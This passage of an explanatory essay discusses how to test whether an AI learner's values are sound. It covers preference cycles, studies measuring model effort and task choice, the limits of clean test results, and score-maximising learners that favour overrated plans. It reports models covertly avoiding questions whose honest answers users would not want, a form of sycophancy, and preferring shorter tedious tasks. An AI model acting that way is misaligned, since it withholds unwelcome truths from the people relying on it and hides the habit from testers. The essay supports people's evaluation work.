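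*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats such inconsistency as information. If a model's choices come from several rankings, we should expect cycles, and averaging those rankings into one hides the cause. A person who wants the lever in the afternoon and a locked door in the evening might also be easier to describe with several rankings.

Even perfect consistency would not show that the values are good, since the heroin learner is perfectly consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have a terrible utility function.

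### Choices that have consequences

A fitted utility function may also fail to predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted about 94 percent of the held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if the work won a competition.

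Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were capable of better work. An obviously harmful cause made the work worse, so the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund.

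This weakens the claim that the fitted utilities act as goals, but they can still matter for safety. The experiment measured how hard the models worked for an outcome, while a learner that advises a hospital has to choose between outcomes. The learner could work equally hard for every patient and still recommend the wrong treatment.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out whatever task they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed this pattern more strongly. Nearly all the models strongly preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective writing they produce when free to write anything.

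The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Other things being equal, a model would choose a different question about 86 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. A tester who grades only the answers a model chose to give would miss it. A learner with this habit might never tell someone that their craving was getting worse.

The study also found fewer cycles in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had. For everyday questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and it weakened slightly to −0.60 when models that strongly favoured one position were excluded. For occupational tasks, excluding those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. The models supplied the labels for the questions, and their labels sometimes differed, so something other than an unwelcome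 truth may explain part of the avoidance. Wang and colleagues had no human results for comparison.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester tries a learner on 20 cases and finds no failures. If the learner fails in a proportion p of all cases, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the tester can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

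p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean results, with no failures | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 cases, 3 divided by n is close enough. A failure rate of 1 percent may be fine for film recommendations, but a learner that advised 1,000 dying patients a year could pass all 300 tests and still misjudge ten patients a year.

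Brown and colleagues needed only two questions because they assumed a lot about the robot. This calculation doesn't require any assumptions about how the learner works, but the cases must be independent and represent the situations the learner will face.

Three hundred rewordings of one story about a pleasure lever are not independent tests. If the learner gives too much weight to cravings, it will probably get all of them wrong, and if it gets one right, the others add little evidence. A tester who uses 15 versions each of 20 stories may learn hardly more than from 20 cases.

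Test cases also stop being independent evidence once a designer has used them to repair the learner. If the designer keeps adding patches until the learner passes, the results show only that the patches work on those cases. Armstrong warns that when designers patch a method until they can think of no more problems, the remaining problems are likely to be ones they couldn't foresee.

Test cases must also match how people will use the system. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) argues that the values an agent shows can differ from those of the language model inside it, and tests agents on 4,335 conflicts between values in 394 working environments. A model that gives sensible answers about end-of-life care in a chat may behave differently when it can read a patient's records and book treatment.

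A random sample of plans does not represent the plans a learner will choose if it maximises its score. Suppose the learner can choose among a million plans and badly overrates one in every thousand. A tester who draws 300 plans at random has a 74 percent chance of drawing none of the overrated ones. But the learner picks the plan with the highest score, and the thousand overrated plans are likely to be near the top.

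Many of those plans may involve situations that nobody has experienced, such as permanent bliss or a life of a thousand years. A tester can't sample these situations, and people's opinions about them are poor evidence. Armstrong notes that people often imagine that reaching a goal will bring lasting satisfaction when it won't. He also asks whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense we understand, and one could ask the same about a patient whose happiness no longer depends on anything that happens to them. With so little evidence, the learner's conclusion comes mostly from its model of humans and its starting beliefs, and thousands of successful tests on ordinary decisions don't test those.

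Testers can still detect some of the signs in the table in such cases without knowing the right answer. They can check what score the learner gives to rewriting everyone's brains, or whether a plan for permanent bliss would lose its value if someone repaired the sensors. But if the learner's answer is that a person should live for a thousand years, and rewording the question doesn't change it, the judge has no experience of such a life to compare it with.
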